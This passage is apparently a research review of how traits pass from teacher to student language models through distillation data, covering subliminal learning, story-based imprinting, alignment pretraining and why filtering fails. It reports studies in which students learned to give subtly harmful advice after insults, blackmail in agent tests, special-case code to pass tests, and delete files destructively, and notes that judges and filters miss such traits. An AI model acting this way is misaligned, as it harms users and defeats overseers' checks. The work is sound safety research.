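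Later evidence counts against the strong version of the claim. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, which needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* had already found that one of three animal biases transferred about equally well with and without LoRA. The best learning rate also varies with the rank, so comparing ranks at one fixed rate can make transfer appear to peak at a particular rank. With the learning rate tuned for each rank and enough distinct examples, animal preferences transfer to Qwen2.5-7B at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning, however, shows no effect at 10,000 examples and needs hundreds of thousands to come close to LoRA.

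So LoRA makes the effect easier to produce with a small dataset but isn't necessary for it. The finding about context holds up better, and it means that a developer who tests a student with only one system prompt could miss a trait that another prompt would bring out.

### More data can make a trait clearer

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, from August 2026, tests the effect of dataset size. With 1,000 number-only examples, a student often picked up the wrong preference. For example, a tiger-loving teacher could produce a student that favored lions. After subtracting the changes in a neutral teacher's student, the preference for the intended animal rose more than the preference for every alternative for only 2 of 16 animals. With 40,000 examples, it did so for 14. Plants needed more data, with 2 of 16 meeting the same standard at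 10,000 examples and 11 at 100,000.

Unsafe behavior also increased. Students of a teacher with an "evil" system prompt gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, according to judge models. The control rate was 2.0%. Human judges gave slightly higher figures but found the same pattern.

The researchers fixed the training set at 60,000 rows and varied how many were unique, repeating examples to fill the rest. Traits came through more clearly with more unique examples, although the improvement eventually leveled off.

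A hypothetical case shows why new examples help. Suppose a particular number makes up 1.1 in every 1,000 numbers from an owl-loving teacher and 1.0 in every 1,000 from a neutral one. With ten numbers per answer, 1,000 answers from each teacher would contain the number about 11 times and 10 times. The difference of 1 is much smaller than its standard deviation of about 4.6, so chance could easily reverse it. With 100,000 answers from each, the counts would be about 1,100 and 1,000, and the difference would be more than twice its standard deviation of about 46. Repeating the first 1,000 answers a hundred times would not help, because it would repeat the same chance variation. A student learns from the frequencies of many different numbers at once, so it may need fewer examples than this.

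A small pilot may therefore show no trait where the full dataset would transfer one, or it may show the wrong trait. A developer planning to train on 100,000 answers would learn more from training students on several dataset sizes and checking whether a preference grows than from training one student on 1,000 answers. The result also complicates the comparison of open and narrow prompts, because answers to a narrow prompt may each express little of a trait but still pass it on if the corpus contains enough of them.

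### A preference from random numbers

Data can sometimes carry a trait even when no model with that trait generated it. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used computer-generated, uniformly random numbers between 0 and 999 as answers to 19,990 prompts. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the full dataset, then estimated how much each number pushed the model toward or away from naming elephants as its favorite animal.

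Next they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists but excluded from the loss the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants. The new student named elephants 80% of the time, up from 17% before training. Excluding the same share at random left the rate near its original level, and excluding the most pro-elephant numbers reduced it almost to zero. The method also raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% but barely changed the rate for polar bears.

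Each random number probably gives the model a tiny push toward or away from elephants, and these pushes roughly cancel over the whole dataset. Excluding the numbers that push one way leaves a net push the other way. Excluding different tenths of the ranking changed the elephant rate fairly steadily, from 1% to 50%, so the effect didn't depend on a few special numbers.

Long and Paulo added information about elephants to numbers that had contained none by using the student's own gradients to decide which ones to leave out. A judge model that picks answers for a corpus might accidentally bias the data in a similar way, but probably much more weakly, because it doesn't optimize its choices against the student's gradients. A fixed list of dangerous numbers wouldn't protect a corpus, because the most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different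 random seeds.

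## What students learn from stories and their characters

"Tell me a story" is the usual example of an open prompt, but stories are a harder case than advice. A chat model speaks for itself when it gives advice, but in a story it speaks for several characters and need not agree with any of them.

### The author and the characters

Suppose a user asks for a story about a cruel schoolteacher. The cruelty comes from the prompt, so any teacher model would include it. The prompt doesn't settle whether the pupils come to admire her, whether the narrator mocks her, or whether she ends the story in disgrace. The story's author makes those choices, and a model that favors strictness might make them differently from a neutral one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a story requires modeling both what each character wants and the story's implicit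 author.

If both teacher models write about cruel schoolteachers because the prompt requires it, the cruelty adds nothing to the measured expression. But the student model still trains on it and could pick up a trait that its teacher never had. A developer who uses story prompts therefore has to watch for the teacher model's own dispositions and, separately, for traits the characters have because of the prompts.

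### Bees, sabotage and spreadsheets

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether a chat model takes on the traits of human characters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on thousands of short stories. In most of the stories, one person asks another for help.

The researchers used two prompts to generate each story. They first asked a model to write a dialogue in which, for example, the helper starts talking about bees whenever someone tells him not to do something. They then asked it to add narration around the dialogue. For the student's training data, they replaced these instructions with a short request for a story about the two characters, which didn't mention the trait, so the student never saw the original instructions.

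The odd trait is a marker of the stories' influence because ordinary side effects of fine-tuning wouldn't make a model bring up bees when a user asks it not to edit a draft. If the model does this, the stories are almost certainly the cause.

In one experiment with a more serious trait, the helper gives good advice until the other character insults him, then stays calm but gives subtly harmful advice. Each training set had 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 showed this sabotage. Another model then played a user seeking advice in twelve new situations, such as adjusting an insulin dose. After training with 100 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. With rude users, the original model gave harmful advice 0.3% of the time, and a model trained only on harmless stories did so 0.9% of the time.

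The 16% may be too high, because a model can also drop safe advice to placate an angry user. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which the user's insult was unrelated to the advice, and the user then presented a safe and an unsafe option in neutral terms. In this test, the 100 stories had almost no effect on GPT-4.1. With 2,000 stories, it recommended the unsafe option after an insult 8% to 64% of the time, depending on the situation. There is strong evidence that a student can learn sabotage when a third of the stories contain it, but weaker evidence that it can when under 2% do.

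Another experiment kept the trait out of the dialogue. In these stories, the helper assists competently with spreadsheets or emotional support and never states a preference. Only the narration hints at one, for instance when the helper's fingers pause at the mention of a spreadsheet. The researchers dropped any story if either of two judge models flagged its narration for naming the preference outright. They then asked Kimi-K2.6 which of two tasks it would prefer.

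| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The student turned the body language in the stories into an explicit choice and extended it to puzzles, which the stories never mentioned. The neutral stories were a necessary control because they shifted GPT-4.1 substantially away from spreadsheets on their own.

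### Which characters the student copies

The researchers also combined 4,000 stories about a helpful character and 4,000 about a dismissive one in the same training set. In half of each group, someone told the character not to do something, and the helpful character then talked about bees or the dismissive one about crows. The other half had no such moment. After training, Kimi-K2.6 talked about the helpful character's animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers repeated the training with the animals swapped and averaged the results, so the gap doesn't come from bees being easier to learn. When a polite person asking for help replaced the dismissive character, the rates were about 30% for the helpful character's animal and 20% for the polite person's.

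The model copies characters that resemble the persona it is playing, which *Story Imprinting* calls the affinity effect. When a system prompt told the trained model to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's marker, so it had learned both characters' markers. A pretrained model with no chat training showed much the same pattern when example dialogues gave it a helpful or a dismissive role.

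"Helpful" and "dismissive" stories can differ in many ways besides the character's manner. To avoid this problem in the cleanest test, the generator wrote a placeholder wherever a helper's mug or sweatshirt named a university. The researchers filled in the names afterwards, so the generator couldn't write differently about a Yale graduate. GPT-4.1 adopted the marker of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from less prestigious ones.

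University names also affected opinions. In another set of stories, some characters argued for putting future generations first and others for helping people alive today. After training on stories that placed the first group at elite universities, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to 55% of open questions, compared with 21% when the second group was at those universities and 28% when the names were random. On a choice between charities, however, training on the random version raised future-focused choices from the original model's 16% to 69%. Most of the change on that question therefore came from training on the debates, but a comparison with only the original model would have attributed it to the universities.

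For the strict teacher model, the affinity effect suggests that a stern schoolteacher who gives patient, expert advice would influence a student more than a stern landlord would, though no one has tested strictness this way. It is also unclear how much these effects would persist in a realistic corpus. Simple triggered behaviors persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data, but the effects in the pretrained model were much weaker in a mixture resembling pretraining text.

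### Training as evidence about the assistant

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is one explanation of why text changes a student's character. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example, a prompt x and an answer y, is evidence about "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training makes the assistant more like that character.

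In its most literal form, this is Bayesian updating. If the assistant might be strict or neutral, then

odds of strict after training = odds before × p(y | x, strict) / p(y | x, neutral)

Suppose a strict assistant would let the stern schoolteacher triumph in 20% of its school stories, and a neutral assistant in 5%. A story with that ending multiplies the odds that its writer is strict by 4. If the user had asked for that ending, both assistants would have written it, and the odds wouldn't change. The logarithm of this likelihood ratio, averaged over a strict teacher model's stories, is the KL divergence that measures expression, provided the student expects each assistant to write as the corresponding teacher model does.

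The persona selection model gives a reason to expect a student to learn more from a story when the prompt is open, even if the text is identical, because a moral that nobody requested is better evidence about its author. Experiments with code offer some support for this. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, but Marks and colleagues report that this broad change disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

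This effect depends on the prompt in the training data, which may differ from the prompt that produced the text. In *Story Imprinting*, detailed instructions dictated the trait, but the student's training data paired each story with only a plain request for one, so the bees looked like the author's free choice.

The same rule gives predictions for other tasks. An essay is usually in the assistant's own voice, so one that praises discipline in answer to a neutral question should be fairly direct evidence of the assistant's views. It should be weak evidence if the user asked for a defense of discipline. A temperature conversion such as "59 °F" should show only that the assistant can do arithmetic, since any competent character would give that answer.

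Marks and colleagues think the literal Bayesian version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, and *Story Imprinting* gives more reasons to doubt it. Third-person stories about humans give no direct evidence about what the assistant is like, and probably no character from pretraining habitually mentions bees after a prohibition. An inference about the author doesn't explain the affinity effect, because the same author wrote as many crow stories as bee stories.

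The paper's alternative is that the student matches internal states. When a helpful assistant is told "don't" in a chat, the student enters a state similar to the one it was in when a helpful character was told the same thing in a story, so it behaves the same way. The paper doesn't specify how to measure that similarity, which makes the account hard to refute, but it did pass one test. The researchers trained a model on stories about a helper who was sarcastic, used lists and ended every reply in French. As system prompts gave the model more of those features, it generally produced that helper's marker more often.

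Subliminal learning is harder to explain with the persona selection model. Nobody reading "285, 574, 384" would guess that its writer loves owls. Transfer also works much better between models with a shared starting point, which shouldn't matter if the student is learning from ordinary evidence about character. In the account by Blank and colleagues, the student learns a nearly constant shift in its internal state and doesn't need to infer anything about character.

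A defender of the formula could reply that each model has private associations. If Qwen links 087 with owls, then for Qwen a list containing 087 is slightly more likely to come from an owl lover. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses subliminal learning to test a related prediction, that pretrained models already contain the ingredients of the assistant's character. The result in its title makes the reply somewhat more plausible. The reply preserves the formula, but a developer could no longer predict what a corpus will teach by asking what sort of person would write it.

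### Documents about good and bad AI

Stories and other documents can also affect a model much earlier in training. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, roughly 1% of the text was synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction passages, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

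The researchers then described a situation to each model, told it that it was an AI, and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The misalignment score is the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows the score after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, with instructions in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Misalignment before later training | After later training |
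|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 21% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 9% |

The benefit of the aligned documents lasted through later training. It also extended to questions from AI safety textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents. On those questions, the score before later training fell from 40% to 6%. The harm from the misaligned documents was less consistent. The model trained on them ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, but when the researchers added misaligned documents only near the end of pretraining, the final score was about 42%.

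The fall from 45% to 9% is weak evidence about fiction in particular, because the synthetic documents closely matched the test situations and described the AI's choice and its reasons at length. Tice and colleagues also tried stories, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion, and these did much worse. The researchers suggest that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not generalize from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes choices. Each version also had only one training run, and the test was a choice between two options.

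Anthropic had more success with stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) took a pretrained Claude model and trained it on 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The model then misbehaved significantly less in tests that tempted it to blackmail people or misbehave in other ways, even though the stories didn't cover those temptations. Training on a larger set that combined such stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though this doesn't show how much the stories contributed. Kutasov and colleagues think that before this training, the model had been treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and reverting to how AIs behave in fiction.

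A small amount of fine-tuning can undo what a model learns from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the altered model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking a student about its values would not have revealed the change.

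### From dictated stories to an author's own values

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the text would show. The prompts for *Story Imprinting* specified the bees and the sabotage, and Kimi-K2 wrote convincing saboteurs as asked. Tice and colleagues fixed whether the AI in each document would behave well, and Kutasov and colleagues asked for stories about an AI that follows the constitution. The results are good evidence that a student can learn from the content of stories, but not that a teacher puts its own values into a story when nobody asks it to.

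Models have strong habits in what they put into stories, but a habit of choosing urban settings isn't a value. The closest evidence about values comes from an experiment with a coin flip. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user would ask for one task if the coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favored the more welcome outcome across many combinations of tasks, while the pretrained version of the model was usually close to 50%.

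The model was writing the user's words here, so its preferences affected events outside the assistant's own speech. Marks and colleagues suggest that one possible explanation is "persona leakage", in which the assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. For the same reason, a strict model might write stories in which stern schoolteachers win. But the coin flip decided between some of the model's most and least preferred tasks, and safety training may discourage any text that leads toward mass poisoning. A mild value such as strictness may not affect a plot to the same degree.

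The missing experiment would compare two teacher models. One would be trained to favor strictness through advice conversations only, with no fiction in its training data, and the other would be a neutral teacher trained on matched conversations. Both would answer the same 2,000 open-ended requests for stories about schools, families and workplaces, and no request would mention discipline. Judges who don't know which model wrote a story would record how strict its characters are and, separately, whether strictness leads to good results and whether the narrator approves of it. If strictness led to good results in 15% of the strict teacher's stories and 10% of the neutral teacher's, the difference would be nearly five times its standard error. A second set of requests would specify the characters and the ending, to check that the difference shrinks when the model has less to decide.

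The next stage would train students on the stories, and it would need to separate the effects of plot and wording. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether traits pass to a student through paraphrases that keep the original meaning. Two of five traits passed strongly, two weakly and one not detectably. Each teacher could write plot outlines, then write prose from both its own outlines and the other teacher's. If students become stricter whenever the strict teacher wrote the outline, they are learning from the plot, but if the author of the prose matters more, they are learning from the wording. The students should come from several model families, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes that traits can cross between models when the prompts cover a broad range of meanings.

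The same stories could also test the persona selection model. One group of students would see each story paired with the open request that produced it, and another would see the same story paired with a request that specifies the ending. If the first group became stricter than the second, the prompt's apparent freedom would be directly affecting what students learn. Both groups should be tested on practical decisions, such as how to respond to an employee who keeps arriving late, because a student's stated opinions may not match what it does.

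The first stage would be inexpensive because it needs no students and only a few thousand stories. If strictness led to good outcomes equally often in both teachers' stories, the strict teacher would not be putting this value into its plots, even if a student can learn a lot from stories scripted by someone else.

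## Filtering, deleting and rewriting examples that carry a trait

A developer may discover that the teacher model favors strictness only after the model has written 100,000 stories. The obvious fix is filtering, in which a judge model reads every story and removes the ones that show the trait. The developer could also delete a whole group of prompts, such as everything set in a school, whether or not the answers show strictness. With rewriting, the developer keeps those prompts but has another model answer them. The most drastic option is to discard the corpus and start again with a different teacher model.

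Filtering can work well when the trait is a fixed phrase. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a teacher wrote out diagnostic reasoning with the correct diagnosis already in its input, and sometimes revealed this with phrases like "ground truth is X". A student trained on that text used the phrases too, even though nobody had told it the diagnosis. A second student, trained after the researchers removed nearly all the phrases, did not use them.

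Moods and values are harder to filter out. A trait is hereditary if it passes from teacher to student through ordinary distillation data even after filtering. The best evidence on these traits comes from Google's Gemini models and from a replication with open models.

### Three hereditary traits in Gemini

By June 2026, Google DeepMind had reason to suspect that Gemini's SFT data caused some of its traits, because SFT-only models resembled the production versions on tests ranging from ethical dilemmas to cheating on a programming task. Yet removing the examples that showed a trait often worked poorly, even though it should remove the trait if SFT causes it.

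A follow-up study looked at three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The first was negative emotion when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong. A judge scored this from 0 to 10. The second was date confusion, or doubting that the year is 2026, which the researchers tested with 800 requests to summarize documents from that year. The third was blackmail in a contrived agent test.

If many examples each teach the same trait, deleting any one group of them may change nothing, which makes the cause hard to find. Google DeepMind therefore swapped data between Gemini's training pipeline and that of Olmo 3, a model that doesn't show these traits. The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and collected four sets of answers. One set was the original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote one set each. They then trained the pretrained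 Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers still showed date confusion and blackmail, while the student trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts did not. The answers must therefore account for the difference. Across the three named teachers, students tended to score higher when their teacher did, though they showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

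Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's own, and the choice of teacher made little difference. Some of Gemini's SFT prompts may provoke frustrated answers, or the prompts may leave open how the model should respond to criticism. The pretrained model also seems to matter, since Olmo's base model scored significantly lower than Gemini's after training on the same data.

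One weakness of the blackmail comparison is that the finished Olmo model hardly ever noticed that it could blackmail anyone, so its clean record may only reflect limited ability. Limited ability doesn't account for the effect of the swap, however, because the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students and, when it did notice, was the least likely to use it.

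Google DeepMind also mixed the two sets of answers at random in different ratios. Date confusion rose roughly in proportion to the share of answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A smaller share seemed to be enough to produce blackmail, although those results were noisier. A filter that caught half of the harmful examples might therefore halve date confusion but barely reduce blackmail.

### Seven explanations for a failed filter

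Google DeepMind considered seven possible reasons why a trait might survive filtering. The swaps make several of them unlikely for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | How the trait survives | Evidence from the swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The judge misses faint versions, and the student generalizes to stronger ones | Still plausible |
| Subliminal learning | The trait is in patterns without meaning | Less likely, because teacher and student had different initial weights |
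| A persona from pretraining | SFT identifies the model as Gemini, which brings in traits it associates with Gemini | Less likely, because the three traits responded differently |
| A persona from SFT | The remaining examples still fit an assistant with the trait | Still plausible |
| Gaps in the prompts | SFT doesn't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining | Unlikely for dates and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
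| Harmful prompts | Some prompts distort the model whatever the answer | Unlikely for dates and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Fixed by pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Unlikely for dates and blackmail, because Olmo's answers removed them |

The case against subliminal learning is inconclusive. Tang, Anand and Paulo used lists of numbers and found weak transfer between models with different initial weights.

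In a replication, Arthur Conmy trained a student model on answers from Google's Gemma, then removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or several related names and trained the student again. It no longer identified as Gemma, but it expressed just as much negative emotion. This is further evidence against the explanation that the student acts distressed because it identifies as Gemma and learned in pretraining that Gemma gets distressed.

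The two remaining explanations are mild examples of the trait and a persona that the student infers from the SFT data. They are hard to tell apart because both predict that a trait grows gradually as the teacher's answers make up more of the data. A more sensitive judge should help with mild examples, but it might not help much if thousands of ordinary answers all fit the same unwanted character.

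### Stricter filters in Conmy's replication

Conmy tested whether a more sensitive filter would stop negative emotion from passing from Gemma to Qwen. Gemma had answered 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, and the first filter had removed the 1,011 answers that a judge scored 1 or more out of 10. Qwen's replies to repeated criticism still averaged 0.68.

Conmy then ran the judge three times and removed every answer that any run had flagged. This removed 1,988 answers, about twice as many as before, but left the trait nearly intact. The student's average fell only to 0.63, and the results for different random seeds overlapped. Of the 977 additional answers removed, 93% were borderline cases that never scored above 2.

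Both averages are low, but well above the average for the control student with a Llama teacher. The Gemma students also expressed more negative emotion per character, so the gap isn't explained by longer replies.

Filtering by topic did no better in another experiment. Qwen3.5-9B denies about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, such as Tiananmen. Conmy fine-tuned a pretrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Qwen's answers to the same 20,000 prompts. A classifier found only 4 examples that touched on sensitive Chinese topics. When trained without those examples, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before training.

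This result makes Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla's finance study, where censorship didn't transfer, less reassuring, because Conmy's prompts also gave Qwen almost nothing to censor. The difference may be that general-purpose prompts include enough other political material to pass on the habit, or that a small pretrained model is easier to influence. A developer therefore can't assume that training data is free of a trait just because it doesn't cover the trait's topic.

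Conmy next wrote 660 questions about China and added them to the training data, without deleting anything. The student's denial rate rose to 48% when Qwen answered them, and fell to about 5% when the more honest Gemma 3 27B did. The new questions made up about 3% of the data but largely determined how the student behaved on that subject. They were similar to the test questions, however, so the experiment doesn't show that the student became more honest about anything else.

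### The 844 role-play prompts

The clearest comparison of deletion and rewriting comes from Conmy. The Nemotron student picked up blackmail from Gemma 4 31B's answers to the same 20,000 prompts, though the Qwen student did not. Conmy identified 844 prompts (4.2%) that seemed to involve role-play, and tried both deleting and rewriting those examples.

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
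| No additional training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Deleting the examples had no effect, but replacing their answers with new ones from Qwen, which itself blackmailed 2% of the time, removed most of the increase in blackmail. This matches what Google DeepMind had found in Gemini. There, the decisive prompts for blackmail were the 540, out of 10,000, that had role-play in an answer. For date confusion, they were the 734 that had a date in an answer.

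Role-play prompts are fairly open, since a request to play a ship's captain leaves most of the dialogue to the model. However, the results don't support the conclusion that this openness let the trait into the data.

Deleting the 844 answers left the student's blackmail rate unchanged, so Gemma's other 19,156 answers were enough to pass on the trait. The simplest explanation is that Qwen's answers taught the student something new. The blackmail test is a kind of role-play in which the model acts as an agent inside a fictional company. Without role-play examples, the student had to extrapolate from the rest of Gemma's answers, while Qwen's answers gave it hundreds of examples of how a more restrained model behaves when it plays a part.

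A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. Deletion raised the log-odds of blackmail, ln[p/(1 − p)], by 0.02, and rewriting lowered them by 1.29. If the effects of different groups of examples simply added up in log-odds, Gemma's role-play answers would have contributed almost nothing, and Qwen's answers would account for the whole improvement.

However, the effects may not simply add up. Gemma's role-play answers and its other answers could each be enough to produce the trait, in which case removing either group alone would change little. There is some evidence for this, since the student still blackmailed when Google DeepMind used Gemini's answers for the role-play prompts and Olmo's for everything else. So role-play answers can carry the trait, though other answers may too.

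Prompts other than role-play also carried the trait. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, where at least one of the two models had refused the request, was enough to increase blackmail, even though refusals have little in common with stories. Role-play may matter because it resembles the test or because Gemini is unusually willing to play along, as Google DeepMind suspects, and neither reason depends on how many answers a prompt permits.

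Two more experiments could settle much of this. In one, the student would train on Gemma's and Qwen's role-play answers together. If blackmail fell about as far as before, Qwen's answers would be responsible, as the honest answers about China apparently were. In the other, Qwen would rewrite the answers to 844 open prompts without role-play, such as requests for poems, and separately the answers to 844 narrow prompts, such as requests for translations, with the lengths matched. Openness would become a plausible explanation only if rewriting the poems helped much more than rewriting the translations.

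### How a filter changes the mix of prompts

Filtering out an answer also removes its prompt, so which prompts remain depends on the teacher. This may matter in the experiment that Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) report in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including "remove", "clean" and "discard", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

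On new tasks where deletion was possible but not necessary, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Part of the increase came from the format of the teacher's plans, which were very short and named a tool immediately. A control student, whose teacher had the same kind of training but with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time. The gap persisted in a separate test where the agents could look around before acting and the tools really ran. The biased teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the untrained model.

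In three runs, the filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's plans, but at most 3 of the 400 plans from a control teacher. After filtering, the biased teacher's data covered only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 original prompts, while the control teachers' data still covered all 60.

Filtering can skew a corpus even when every remaining plan is harmless. Suppose a biased teacher plans 100 tasks about old files and 100 about reports, and names a deletion tool in 60 of the old-file plans and 10 of the report plans. Removing those plans leaves 40 about old files and 90 about reports, so the share about old files falls from 50% to 31%. None of the remaining plans deletes anything, but the student gets fewer examples of what else to do with an old file, which is where it needs them.

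A judge that reads one plan at a time can't detect this. Dang and colleagues had a Qwen model audit the filtered plans, and it removed 1 of 1,200. The student models became no safer, with an average destructive rate of 41.8%.

The evidence that selection carries the trait is weak. In 8 of 10 conditions, students tended to be more destructive when the filter had kept less data, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.109). The strength of the teacher's bias could also explain the pattern, since a more strongly biased teacher would lose more plans to the filter and might pass on more of its bias in other ways. With models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the data and the bias still transferred, so transfer doesn't require heavy selection. A direct test would train a student on a neutral teacher's plans, using only the prompts for which the biased teacher's plans passed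 the filter. If that student also became destructive, the choice of prompts would be responsible.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) shows that a biased judge can pass its traits to a neutral student just by marking which of two answers it prefers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge that favored a particular animal scored lists of invented words or numbers that the student had written. The student's preference shifted toward that animal in 17 of 48 setups. The shifts were very small, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family. Choosing a filter from another family is therefore an easy precaution.

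### Clean answers that still carry a trait

Resampling the teacher until it gives an acceptable answer mostly avoids the problem of lost prompts, but an acceptable answer can still convey the disposition behind it. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems that each came with one incorrect test. A system prompt encouraged it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat by writing code for specific test cases. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only honest ones, and trained the model on them without the system prompt. It then cheated more often than the baseline model on new problems of the same kind.

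The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. In half of the honest examples, the reasoning mentioned the tests, and in about a third it stated an intention to pass them. Training on the model's honest solutions reduced cheating when the system prompt was the same in generation and training. The danger therefore seems to come from generating text under one instruction and training on it under a more innocent one, which developers often do. Other OpenAI models trained on the same solutions also cheated more than they did after ordinary training, so a hidden pattern specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation.

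Kutasov and colleagues also found that examples of correct behavior worked better when they included the ethical reasons for it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up an unethical shortcut, and its rate of misbehavior in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. In many of the transcripts, the assistant just ignored the shortcut. When the researchers prompted for answers that discussed the ethical reasons and trained on those instead, the rate fell to about 3%.

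Their most efficient dataset had the model advise users who faced ethical dilemmas. Finally, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. Skipping that step raised misbehavior from about 1% to 19%. Rewriting can thus do much more than remove a fault if the new text gives the student model something better to imitate.

This may also explain why Tice and colleagues gained more in pretraining from adding documents than from removing them. Many of the added documents show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. A model that never reads about such choices may have no good example to follow when it has to make one.

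The choice of rewriting model also matters, because a teacher's preferences can pass to a student through its paraphrases. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the largest effect was 19 percentage points, for a preference for dolphins, and it was still 18 points when the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins. The teacher and student were the same model, which makes this kind of transfer more likely, so a rewriter from a different model family than the student would probably be safer.

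### The cost of a new teacher

Changing the teacher for the whole corpus removes the need to find the harmful examples, but it can also make the student less capable. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on a test of learning from context. Kimi-K3 scored highest of the teachers, at 27.0, but its student scored lowest. In one of its short reasoning traces, that student addressed the practical half of a request and missed the personal half.

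Students tend to adopt their teacher's style of reasoning, which may be part of why training on another model's data degrades their capabilities. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports less damage when that data is just lists of numbers, which shouldn't affect how the student reasons. Training on another model's answers to a small group of prompts should do less damage than training on a whole new corpus, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

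A different teacher brings its own dispositions too. Replacing Gemma with Qwen would reduce blackmail but might introduce censorship.

### Choosing a repair

Before repairing the data, the developer should confirm that the trait is inherited by comparing a student trained on the teacher's answers with one trained on a neutral teacher's answers. This needn't be expensive. Conmy paid about $3 for 20,000 answers from Gemma and about $30 to train a student on them. If the two students behave alike when each is trained on a full-size corpus, there is no inherited trait to repair.

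If they differ, the next step is to replace the teacher's answers with the neutral teacher's, one group of prompts at a time, and see which replacements reduce the trait. The groups should include some with no obvious connection to the trait, since few people would have guessed that role-play mattered for blackmail.

| What the tests show | Repair | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The trait is a phrase or format that a search can find | Filter it out | Search the student's answers, and compare the mix of prompts before and after |
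| The problem appears even when a neutral teacher answers certain prompts | Delete those prompts | Test how the student handles similar requests without them |
| New answers to a small group of prompts remove most of the trait | Rewrite that group with a model that lacks the trait | Rewrite a random group of the same size for comparison, and test situations unlike the rewritten prompts |
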